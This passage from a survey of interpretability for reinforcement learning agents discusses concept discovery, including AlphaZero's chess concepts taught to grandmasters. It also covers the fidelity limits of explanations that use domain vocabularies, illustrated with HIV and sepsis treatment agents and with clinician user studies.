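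The most important concept for basketball images was the players' jerseys. The researchers looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. A person listing concepts for basketball would probably have thought of the ball but might well have forgotten the jerseys.

The groups also made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out 99% of the time for groups from ACE and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand.

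ACE would be a natural next step for PolicyExplainer, since Mishra and colleagues want to relax the requirement that the agent's features already be readable. But Ghorbani and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, and a jersey is a concept people already have. ACE would also miss any concept that isn't visible in a patch of an image, such as a plan that takes ten moves.

Sparse autoencoders search for features in the activations themselves. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why this is difficult for a robot that acts on camera images and a written instruction. Nearly all the numbers in its activations are non-zero at nearly every step, and no single number corresponds to something a person could name, such as the gripper holding a black bowl. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more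 features than there are numbers in its activations, so the features overlap.

Suppose a network represents three features with two numbers. "Gripper closed" adds (1, 0), "bowl in view" adds (0, 1), and "drawer open" adds (1, 1). An activation of (1, 1) could then mean that the drawer is open, or that the gripper is closed and the bowl is in view. A sparse autoencoder favours fewer active features, so it would activate only "drawer open". This is a reasonable guess if most features are rare, but it can be wrong.

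*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the method to 500 recorded attempts by a robot, looking for features linked to success or failure. From the activations $h$ it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(h - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad a = \text{TopK}(z, 64), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and TopK keeps the 64 largest of 2,048 features. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. A person then has to work out what the moments when a feature is active have in common.

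Robots of this kind often learn by copying demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the method needs only a network's activations, so it also works on reinforcement learning agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it on an agent that selects shapes and buckets in a game with rules. An extra term in the training loss encourages the features to predict the agent's actions. The paper scores the features by how well they match human concepts, such as which shape the agent selected. This is a useful check on the method, but it can't identify a new concept, because a feature that matches no human concept would get a low score whether it was a discovery or noise.

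*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most interpretability research focuses on concepts people can readily understand, and argues that a reusable unit of information can be a concept even if it has no natural human description. Researchers who accept this need a way to tell discoveries from noise that doesn't rely on such descriptions.

### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games. They tested these concepts by trying to teach them, first to a weaker program and then, if the program could learn them, to four of the world's best players.

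AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the search produces a preferred sequence of moves and others that AlphaZero considers worse. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of numbers $v$ that helps distinguish the preferred plan from the others. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the worse sequence, they solve

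$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T .$$

The concept must therefore be at least as strong at every step of the preferred plan. Minimising the sum of the absolute values keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, so the concept contains little irrelevant information. An all-zero $v$ would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to rule it out. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. The researchers also added worse sequences that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer possible values for $v$.

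The researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are more likely to involve ideas the program learned late in training. The researchers also chose layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games did. In one layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while those from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the grandmasters' games don't, although a dimension isn't the same as a concept.

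**Teachability.** The researchers collected positions in which each concept motivated AlphaZero's plan. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they kept, students learned faster from the concept's own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

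**Novelty.** Let $u_i^h$ be the main directions in the activations from human games, and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score compares how well $k$ directions of each kind can reconstruct the concept:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2 .$$

A positive score means the human directions leave a larger error. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

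The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
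| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12.

The result is promising, but the study was very small. With about four puzzles per concept at each stage, a few easier puzzles in the second set could explain much of a gain. The weaker programs had a comparison group that learned from random positions, but the grandmasters had none, so their gains may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely for world-class players, who routinely look for unobvious ideas.

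One concept shows how hard it can be to put such a discovery into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice.

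The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, which would fit many ordinary plans. They found statistical links to known concepts, such as space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the new one.

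The study is therefore better evidence that experts can learn from an agent's examples than that they need new words. Schut and colleagues say that a truly novel concept may require a new term, but they taught with puzzles to avoid this problem.

### Objections from the clinic

A person may give a discovered concept the wrong name. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups of image patches in one word, and on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". A similar disagreement could be dangerous in medicine, where missed doses and drug resistance can both raise a patient's viral load but require different responses.

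Letting the model choose the name isn't necessarily safer. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini. Yet no person would guess that "lack" meant a short answer.

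They checked a name or description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model still behaved the same way. This check could be adapted for doctors, who would read a description of a concept and use it to sort patients they haven't seen before. If their sorting disagreed with the agent's, the description would need more work.

In the earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues also recommend using an unfamiliar label at first. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A label such as "sentiment$_M$" would remind people that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from theirs.

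Teaching also takes time that clinicians may not have. The grandmasters analysed each puzzle in depth, and a doctor can't do that between appointments. A hospital could teach a new term once, during training, if it came up often enough to justify the effort. Hewitt and colleagues suggest choosing concepts just beyond what the learner already knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models track what a user understands and adapt their explanations to it. That could shorten the lessons, but doctors would also need to know that the model was teaching the concept correctly.

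The hardest problem is that nobody can check a new term against existing medical knowledge. A doctor can dispute a claim of viral suppression because the term has an accepted meaning. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to test there than in science or medicine. Hewitt and colleagues would count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request for longer answers. That standard is too low for choosing drugs, because a term could let a doctor control the agent without corresponding to anything in the patient.

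### What a new medical term would need

None of these studies tested a new term with clinicians or patients, but the simulated HIV patients can illustrate what a hospital might ask for. Two of them had identical readings, though only one needed treatment to recover. Suppose an agent that remembers earlier readings learns to tell such patients apart, and researchers find a feature in its network that is active only for patients who can recover without treatment.

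A neutral label for the feature, such as "type R", would be safer than "strong immune system". The researchers could define type R as an immune response that rises by at least a quarter over five days without drugs, which a laboratory could test. This definition separates the two simulated patients, because the immune response rises in only one of them.

A doctor could check this definition by repeating the calculation with the two readings. Zytek and colleagues cite a survey that tested this ability by giving 35 people the formulas for some features and asking them to calculate new values. Clinicians could take a similar test. The definition should also list everything that goes into the term. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide the effect of race in a feature called "socioeconomic factors".

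The researchers would then have to show that the agent uses the concept as defined. If they changed a patient's earlier reading so that the patient no longer counted as type R, the agent's recommendation should usually change too. If it didn't, the definition would describe something that is only correlated with the feature the agent uses.

The term would also have to predict outcomes in patients whose records weren't used to discover it, preferably at another hospital, and improve on predictions from the CD4 count and viral load. Even then, it wouldn't justify stopping anyone's drugs. The SMART trial's rule for interrupting treatment harmed patients even though it used the CD4 count, which every HIV doctor understands. A rule based on an unfamiliar term would need its own trial. Until then, a doctor could reasonably order another test because a patient is "type R", but not change a prescription.

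"Type R" would fail a more basic requirement today, because clinics don't routinely measure the immune response. Researchers would have to find a substitute that clinics do measure, or persuade laboratories to offer a new test.

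## What is lost when the two vocabularies differ

Teaching doctors a term like "type R" takes effort, so it matters how much explanations lose without it. Part of the loss is easy to calculate. If an agent makes a distinction that the expert's features can't express, any explanation in those features will misdescribe some of the agent's decisions. If the agent itself can use only the expert's features, the explanations can be accurate, but the decisions may get worse.

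### A limit on fidelity

All the states with the same description $\phi(s)$ form a cell. A surrogate $g$ that receives only the description has to give one answer for the whole cell. Let $d(s)$ be the share of the time that the agent is in state $s$. (The earlier formula for fidelity counted every state equally.) With one term for each cell $z$, fidelity is

$$F(g) = \sum_{z}\;\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=z} d(s)\,\mathbb{1}\big[g(z)=\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \sum_{z}\,\max_{a}\sum_{\substack{s:\,\phi(s)=z\\ \pi(s)=a}} d(s).$$

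The surrogate is most faithful when it predicts the agent's most common action in each cell. The right-hand side adds up how often the agent takes those actions, which gives the highest fidelity any surrogate can have. This limit is 100% only if the agent always takes the same action within a cell.

Suppose an invented HIV agent chooses among three drug combinations, A, B and C. The explanation vocabulary has two features, viral load and CD4 count, each either high or low. The agent also receives the result of a drug resistance test, which the vocabulary lacks. Out of every 100 patients:

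| Viral load | CD4 count | Patients | Commonest choice | Patients who get it | Patients who get C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 40 | A | 30 | 10 |
| High | High | 20 | B | 12 | 8 |
| Low | High | 15 | B | 15 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 25 | B | 20 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | | 77 | 23 |

The best surrogate is the rule "A if viral load is high and CD4 count is low, otherwise B", which has a fidelity of 77%. A larger tree or a language model couldn't do better with the same two features. The features are still useful, because without them the best answer would be B every time, which is right for only 47 patients.

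The 23 patients who get C all have drug-resistant virus. Adding resistance to the vocabulary splits three of the cells in two, and the rule "C if the virus is resistant, otherwise as before" has a fidelity of 100%.

The first rule is right for every patient without resistance and wrong for every patient with it. Its fidelity of 77% is an average over both groups and doesn't show how reliable the rule is for a given patient, so it makes sense to report fidelity separately for groups of patients that doctors care about.

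Some programs avoid naming the wrong action by querying the agent for its action. But if they can use only viral load and CD4 count, they have to give the same reason for different actions. One patient gets A "because viral load is high and CD4 count is low", and the next gets C for the same reason.

This limit is separate from the usual trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes how that trade-off becomes easier when a surrogate covers only a small region instead of the whole model. A smaller region wouldn't help here, because two patients with the same description fall in the same region however small it is.

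Using exact readings instead of "high" and "low" can make the limit look higher than it is. If no two patients have identical readings, each cell contains one patient and the formula gives 100%. But unless the exact readings reveal resistance, a surrogate could only reach 100% by memorising these patients, and it would fail on new ones.

Aliasing is impossible if the description determines the agent's whole state, as it does for the taxi. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) proves that its readable representation matches the original game states one to one. Any errors there therefore come from the surrogate, and better training could in principle remove them.

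Researchers can look for aliasing directly in other agents by running each agent on many states, grouping the states by description, and listing the groups in which it takes different actions. A doctor who saw that two patients with the same description were on different drugs would probably soon ask about resistance.

### Which states an agent can treat as one

Researchers who wanted to make decision problems smaller had already studied when an agent can ignore the differences between states. They call this state abstraction, and Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the various approaches together. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the five types:

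| What the merged states share | Is the best policy for the merged states also best for the original problem? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes |
| Q-values under every policy | Yes |
| Q-values under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

Perfect fidelity requires only that the agent being explained takes the same action in all states that are merged together, which is a version of the condition in the last row. A vocabulary can therefore be good enough to explain an agent but not to train one.

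For example, suppose drug A is the right choice for both a mild and a severe condition. The patient's future is worth 10 points in the mild condition and 2 in the severe one. Earlier, a doctor chooses between treatment X, which subtracts 1 point and leads to the mild condition, and treatment Y, which subtracts nothing and leads to the severe one. X is better, by 9 points to 2.

If the vocabulary has one name for both conditions, X and Y appear to lead to the same condition. An agent trained on these descriptions would choose Y because it is free. But a surrogate with the same vocabulary could copy a well-trained agent perfectly, because that agent chooses X and then gives drug A in either condition.

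Walsh and colleagues found the same problem in a grid world whose states have a row, a column, a colour and a counter. The column alone determines the best action, but the value of that action also depends on the row. Planning with only the column gave a worse policy in new versions of the grid, while planning with both row and column gave the best one.

Explanations that compare Q-values also need a more detailed vocabulary. For example, a surrogate without the taxi's destination could still choose a best move at every step before the pickup, but no single Q-value would be right for all four destinations.

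These results apply only to states that match exactly, which is rare among real patients. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies merging states that are merely similar. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for conditions under which the best policy for merged states remains best in the original problem. Calling a viral load "high" or "low" is a rough merging of this kind, and it is not guaranteed to be harmless.

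### When the agent has to use the expert's features

If the invented HIV agent could see only the four cells, its explanations could have perfect fidelity, but it would have to treat patients with and without resistance alike. For one decision, with the original policy $\pi$ making all later ones, the loss is

$$L(g) = \sum_s d(s)\,\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - Q^{\pi}(s,g(\phi(s)))\big].$$

Each wrong choice therefore counts in proportion to what it costs. Suppose a patient with resistance who doesn't get C loses 8 points if viral load is high and CD4 count is low, and 2 points otherwise. Giving C to a patient who doesn't need it costs 2 points in side effects. If the remaining combination is always worse, the losses per 100 patients are:

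| Viral load | CD4 count | Everyone gets the commonest choice | Everyone gets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 10 × 8 = 80 | 30 × 2 = 60 |
| High | High | 8 × 2 = 16 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Low | High | 0 | 15 × 2 = 30 |
| Low | Low | 5 × 2 = 10 | 20 × 2 = 40 |

The best policy gives C to everyone in the first row and B to everyone else, for a total loss of 86 points. Always giving the most common choice loses 106 points. But the best policy agrees with the original agent for only 57 patients, while the most common choice agrees for 77. A surrogate trained to match as many actions as possible may therefore be a poor replacement for the agent.

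In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) showed how a restricted policy can fall short of the best one, using a line of 200 states. States 10 to 15 gave a reward of 1, and states 180 to 190 gave 0.1. The policy could switch between the two actions at only one point on the line, so it couldn't match the best policy everywhere.

Choosing the switching point that matched the most actions gave poor results, even with the exact Q-values. That policy was right across a large region where the choice hardly mattered and wrong in a smaller one where it mattered a lot. Farahmand and colleagues instead weighted each mistake by the gap between the two Q-values:

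$$\sum_i \big|Q(s_i,1)-Q(s_i,2)\big|\;\mathbb{1}\big[\pi(s_i)\neq \text{best action in } s_i\big].$$

With this weighting, their method found the best policy that a single switching point allows. When they removed the smaller reward, the best policy needed only a single switching point, and counting mistakes equally also worked. The same weights would also help judge explanations. In the HIV example, the explanation is wrong for 23 patients, but ten of them account for 80 of the 106 points.

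The researchers also tested the method on the simulated HIV patient. The standard approach, which Ernst and colleagues had used, picks the drugs with the highest estimated Q-value. For the new version, the researchers trained a second set of 30 decision trees to choose the drugs. They controlled the trees' complexity by setting the minimum number of data points a branch needed to split, from 2 (the most complex trees) to 2,000 (the simplest).

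The new version did better than the standard approach at settings from 2 to 100, by up to 24%. Very simple policies did badly because they couldn't express an effective treatment schedule. Each result was an average over 50 runs of 5,000 simulated days of treatment.

The improvement also appeared with the most complex trees, so simplicity can't be the only reason for it. Learning the policy separately from the Q-values probably helped. The experiment limited how complex the policy could be but not which features it could use, so the agent had all six readings throughout. It shows that a policy can be too simple for this task, but not what the agent would lose if it had only viral load and CD4 count.

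An agent can also lack information that nobody left out on purpose. The two simulated patients, for example, have identical readings but different immune systems. An agent with only the current readings has to treat them alike, so a surrogate could copy the agent perfectly while one patient got the wrong treatment.

### Evidence from sepsis

Sepsis research gives some idea of how these losses might look with real patients. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and have to keep adjusting the doses.

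Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, used the records of 19,418 intensive-care patients to train seven kinds of neural network to turn 33 vital signs and laboratory results into a list of unnamed numbers. Each network learned to predict a patient's next readings, and six of the seven also took earlier readings into account. A separate algorithm then learned to use these numbers to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

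The researchers also tried to bring the numbers closer to the way doctors describe patients. They changed the training loss to

$$\text{prediction error} - \lambda\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the numbers correlate with three clinical severity scores. One was SOFA, which adds up grades for the failure of six organ systems. Without this change, the numbers didn't reflect the scores.

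Adding the correlation term separated survivors more clearly from patients who died in plots of most of the representations shown. But the predictions became slightly worse, or noticeably worse for two networks, and the researchers found no benefit for treatment. This suggests the severity scores don't capture everything useful for choosing treatment. However, the main results don't include a policy trained directly on the 33 named readings, so they don't show how much an agent would lose by using those instead.

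Three of the six networks that took history into account beat the one that used only current readings, and one of those three produced the best policy overall. The other three did worse. A more complicated representation is therefore not always better, even when it doesn't have to be readable.

Other studies of learned representations also leave the question open. *Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Active Feature Acquisition* (2020) found that agents in a simulator with eight named features did better when a separate model first learned to fill in missing measurements. The advantage came from handling missing data well, not from abandoning named features. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, reported promising results with representations learned from graphs but found them difficult to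 learn.

Some of the loss may come from rounding the expert's features rather than from the features themselves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, studied doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for patients with sepsis after surgery. They point out that SOFA gives platelet counts of 102 and 149 the same grade but puts 99 in a worse one, even though 102 is much closer to 99. They replaced the steps with smooth curves for the same six organ systems and trained agents with both versions:

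| Algorithm | Mortality, stepped score | Mortality, smooth score | Days in hospital, stepped | Days in hospital, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.37% | 1.13% | 10.18 | 8.08 |
| Double DQN | 1.26% | 1.07% | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| BCQ | 1.26% | 0.94% | 10.89 | 10.55 |
| CQL | 1.17% | 0.74% | 9.92 | 9.42 |

Mortality was lower with the smooth score for all four algorithms, but the hospital stay was longer for one. These results are weak evidence about vocabulary because the agent's reward was also based on the score, so changing the score changed the agent's objective as well as its description of the patient.

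The figures also come from patients treated by doctors, not by an agent. Liu and colleagues looked at patients whose doctors made the same choices as the agent at least 70% of the time, and those patients may have been healthier to begin with. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that records reflect doctors' habits, hospital practices and how doctors select patients for treatment, and that any policy learned from them needs testing on new patients. In Matsson and colleagues' sepsis results, random treatment came out best, which shows how badly estimates from records can go wrong.

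### The right action for the wrong reason

An explanation can have high fidelity and still name a feature that the agent doesn't use. Suppose the vocabulary in the HIV example has no feature for resistance but includes whether the patient has taken HIV drugs for more than five years. Of the 23 patients with resistance, 22 have taken them that long, as has one of the 77 without it. The rule "C after more than five years of treatment, otherwise as before" is wrong for two patients, so its fidelity is 98%.

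The rule is still a bad explanation, because the agent uses the resistance test, not the length of treatment. A doctor who believed the rule might not think of C for someone who had just caught a resistant virus and had never taken HIV drugs. The doctor might also expect every patient to need C after five years. Adding the proxy raised fidelity from 77% to 98% but made the explanation more misleading, since the first rule didn't give a false reason for choosing C.

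Users are less likely to notice such an error when the explanation matches what they already believe. Long treatment gives the virus more opportunity to become resistant, so the rule would sound reasonable to a doctor. Similarly, the saliency maps for *Pong* looked sensible because people expect a player to watch the ball. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* warns that inaccurate explanations of more complex agents could still increase users' satisfaction and trust. A doctor's agreement with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

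### Hiding a cause inside a broad concept

A vocabulary can also include the feature that matters under a name that hides it. Zytek and colleagues warn that the term "socioeconomic factors" can hide race, using the example of a hypothetical model that predicts whether someone will commit another crime and gives Black people a higher risk score.

Suppose the features contribute the following amounts to one person's risk score:

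| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Race | +0.30 |
| Income | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.05 |
| "Socioeconomic factors" (total) | +0.15 |

The total for "socioeconomic factors" is correct, but it hides the largest contribution and makes the combined effect look modest. A fidelity test wouldn't detect this, because the combined feature can carry all the information the model needs. There may be no aliasing either, since two people who differ only in race can have different values for the combined feature.

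Zytek and colleagues add that developers can hide patterns by how they divide numbers into ranges. If a model treats people very differently above and below the age of 21, a range of 18 to 25 conceals the change. Unlike the combined feature, this range causes aliasing, so comparing people with the same description would reveal the change.

An explanation can conceal an influence without anyone intending it. In the sepsis study by Killian, Zhang and colleagues, the learned numbers matched two of the severity scores more closely when the networks also received demographic information. The researchers concluded that the scores are strongly entangled with demographics. An explanation such as "more fluid because severity is high" could therefore include the effect of a patient's age without the doctor realising it. Showing the doctor how much each factor contributes to the severity score would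 help.

### Tests that can expose a wrong explanation

The most direct test is to change one feature, leave the others alone and see whether the agent's action changes. In the HIV example, the most useful patients are the rare ones for whom resistance and long treatment don't go together:

| Patient | Resistant virus | More than five years of treatment | Choice if the agent uses resistance | Choice if the agent uses length of treatment |
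|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | C | A or B |
| 2 | No | Yes | A or B | C |

These patients barely affect fidelity because they make up only two in every hundred. But only they can show which feature the agent uses, so researchers should look for more of them or create more by editing records. Elashkin and Grumberg's search method could help, but it requires discrete features, so viral load would have to be divided into ranges.

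*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) shows what such tests can find in an agent that appears to work perfectly. The agent chose fluids and vasopressors in ICU-Sepsis, a simulation built from about 17,000 patient records. The simulation sorts patients' conditions into 716 states and describes each with 47 clinical features. Under the agent's policy, 87.51% of simulated patients survived, the highest rate any policy can achieve. The worst possible policy would save 63.3%.

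Gross then disconnected one feature at a time from the agent's neural network and recalculated the survival rate. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered far more than any other feature. In a second test, Gross shuffled each feature's values among the states and recorded how the agent's choices changed. The previous fluid dose was the most important feature in 93.4% of states.

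Gross suspects that the agent learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organs. That could be dangerous in a hospital where doctors dose differently. All 47 features have clinical meanings, and the survival rate didn't indicate a problem. A high-fidelity surrogate might not have revealed it either. With only 716 states to copy, a large enough tree could probably match the agent using organ function alone, and its explanations would sound much more reassuring.

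The simulation is a benchmark, not a guide to medical practice. The tests show that the agent depends on the previous dose, but not why. Because the simulation has few states, the network may be using the dose partly as a label to tell them apart.

Removing or shuffling one feature can also give a false negative. If an agent receives two readings that nearly always agree, it may do just as well with only one of them, so both seem unimportant. Changing them together would show that the agent relies on the information they share, and making them disagree would show which one it follows.

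Some changes to a patient's features create patients who couldn't exist, such as someone with a high viral load and no virus in any cell. The agent has never encountered such a patient, so its response may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing real patients who differ in only one respect, though these may be hard to find.

Agents that work from images are harder to test. To test whether an agent responds to tumour size, someone would have to enlarge the tumour in the scan without changing anything else the agent might respond to.

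Auditors can test a concept like "socioeconomic factors" by changing the inputs it combines one at a time. If changing only a person's race changes the risk score, the model uses race, whatever the explanation calls it. An outside auditor needs access to the model's original inputs to run this test, and a developer who wanted to hide the effect of race would have a reason to refuse that access.

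## Whether explanations in domain terms help people

Doctors on a ward have to judge an agent from its recommendation and any explanation that comes with it, because they can't test the agent by changing its inputs one at a time, as an auditor with access to it could. Researchers have studied how people respond to explanations, with participants ranging from paid online volunteers to intensive-care consultants. But they have measured different things: which explanation people prefer, how much they trust the agent, whether they can predict its actions, and whether they make better decisions.

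Trust, a person's willingness to rely on the agent, is easy to confuse with understanding, which is knowledge of how the agent behaves. Understanding lets a person predict the agent's actions and recognise when its reasons don't apply. Better understanding can reduce trust. For example, someone who learned that the *Pong* agent followed its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball would understand the agent better and have good reason to rely on it less.

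### Ratings from students and clinicians

Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer's diagrams with text explanations produced by Hayes and Shah's method. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both systems. In each, they read nine explanations of the taxi agent's choices, three for each type of question (why, why not and when). They told the experimenter when they thought they understood an explanation, and later rated each system from 1 to 7.

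Every student rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 for ease of understanding, and no one rated the text explanations above 5. The trust ratings differed almost as much. But both systems described the taxi with the same features, so the study can't show whether familiar features help. The explanations differed in length as well as format, because the text listed every condition that applied, while PolicyExplainer showed at most three rules.

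The timings are hard to compare because some students gave up on the text. On completed tasks, "why" questions took an average of 40 seconds with PolicyExplainer and 98 with the text, while "when" questions took 56 seconds with either. Nobody checked whether students who said they understood an explanation had understood it correctly.

Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines also tried the program on the simulated HIV patient. A visualisation expert operated it while they decided what to look at. All three found it easy to use, and two said asking questions helped them think through other points of view. Their suggestions included replacing Q-values with confidence values and adding more annotations. One noticed a cluster of similar patients and took it as a sign that the agent had learned to give "same drugs to similar patients", which would make its choices consistent but not necessarily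 correct.

None of the comments in the paper mentions that clinics don't routinely measure most of the six features, or that guidelines advise against stopping treatment. A doctor deciding on a real patient's drugs would probably have raised both points. The sessions therefore seem to have tested whether the display was clear more than whether the advice was sound.

Tschernutter and colleagues emailed four questions to ten practitioners, mostly doctors, in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. Three questions asked them to rate how interpretable different policies were, from 0 for a black box to 10 for fully transparent. The policies were the hyperboxes, a decision tree and a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight. All three drew on the same list of 12 patient features, so this study also varied the format rather than the vocabulary. The ratings were broadly similar, with a slight preference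 for the tree.

In answer to the fourth question, nine practitioners said they would consider using recommendations in the hyperbox format. However, they had already read in the email that the other two systems had no theoretical guarantees of accuracy, which may have encouraged that answer. The email also applied the boxes to two example patients for them, and nobody had to use the policy or look for a fault in it.

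A larger and more careful survey leaves a similar gap. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, recruited 39 hospital nurses and physicians to judge explanations of a neural network's predictions. The network estimated the risk that a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, the clinicians saw three kinds of explanation:

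- scores for how much each measurement contributed to the risk
- a changed version of the patient whom the network would place at lower risk
- an if-then rule, with conditions such as a heart rate above 92.

Clinicians reported that all three kinds of explanation increased their trust in and understanding of the network. The contribution scores had the strongest effects, and nearly half the clinicians preferred to see several kinds together. The explanations also led them to change their rankings of the measurements that mattered most.

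All five patients were at high risk, and the network classified them all correctly. Because the clinicians never saw a wrong prediction, Brown and colleagues couldn't test whether an explanation would make clinicians trust a wrong prediction. A change in someone's ranking also shows only that the explanation influenced them, not that the new ranking is better.

Some clinicians don't particularly want explanations. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025) reports interviews about software that reads heart tracings. Most of the clinicians said they didn't necessarily need to know how an algorithm reached its decision if high accuracy was guaranteed, and one wanted to know less because they were already overwhelmed. That attitude is reasonable for a well-tested device, but nobody can guarantee high accuracy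 for an agent that recommends HIV drugs.

### Predicting what the agent will do

A prediction is a better test of understanding than a rating because it can be checked against what the agent does. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) paid 147 people online to predict an agent's actions, 72 in the HIV simulator and the rest in a grid of coloured tiles. Each person studied examples of states and the agent's actions in them, then predicted its action in nine new states.

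The researchers considered two ways people might generalise from the examples. In imitation learning, a person finds the most similar example and copies its action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person first infers the agent's goal and then works out what it would do next. They chose one set of examples to suit each approach. For HIV, the imitation learning set had 12 separate states, and the inverse reinforcement learning set had four sequences of three states.

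| Examples chosen for | HIV simulator | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 45% correct | 38% correct |
| Inferring the goal | 33% correct | 37% correct |
| Guessing at random | 25% correct | 20% correct |

In the HIV task, the better set of examples raised the average score from three correct answers out of nine to four, while guessing would give just over two. An algorithm that imitated similar examples got six right with the first set, so people were missing much of the information in it.

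When Lage and colleagues asked people how they had decided, 78% of those in the HIV task described some form of imitation, and only one described the purpose of a drug. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the six measurements. Participants saw coloured bars, so they couldn't reason that a patient with a high viral load might need a drug that lowers it.

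People also disagreed about what made two patients similar. Some compared the heights of the bars, while others compared the overall shape of the graph. An invented example with three bars shows why this matters:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 | 4 | 1 | Treatment A |
| Second example | 4 | 7 | 3 | Treatment B |
| New patient | 4 | 8 | 2 | ? |

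Someone comparing heights would choose treatment B, because no bar differs from the matching bar in the second example by more than 1. Someone else might compare shapes and choose A, because the new patient's bars are twice as high as those in the first example. Both people see the same feature vector, but they compare different properties of it. The designer who chooses $\phi$ therefore can't assume that readers will compare states the way the algorithm does.

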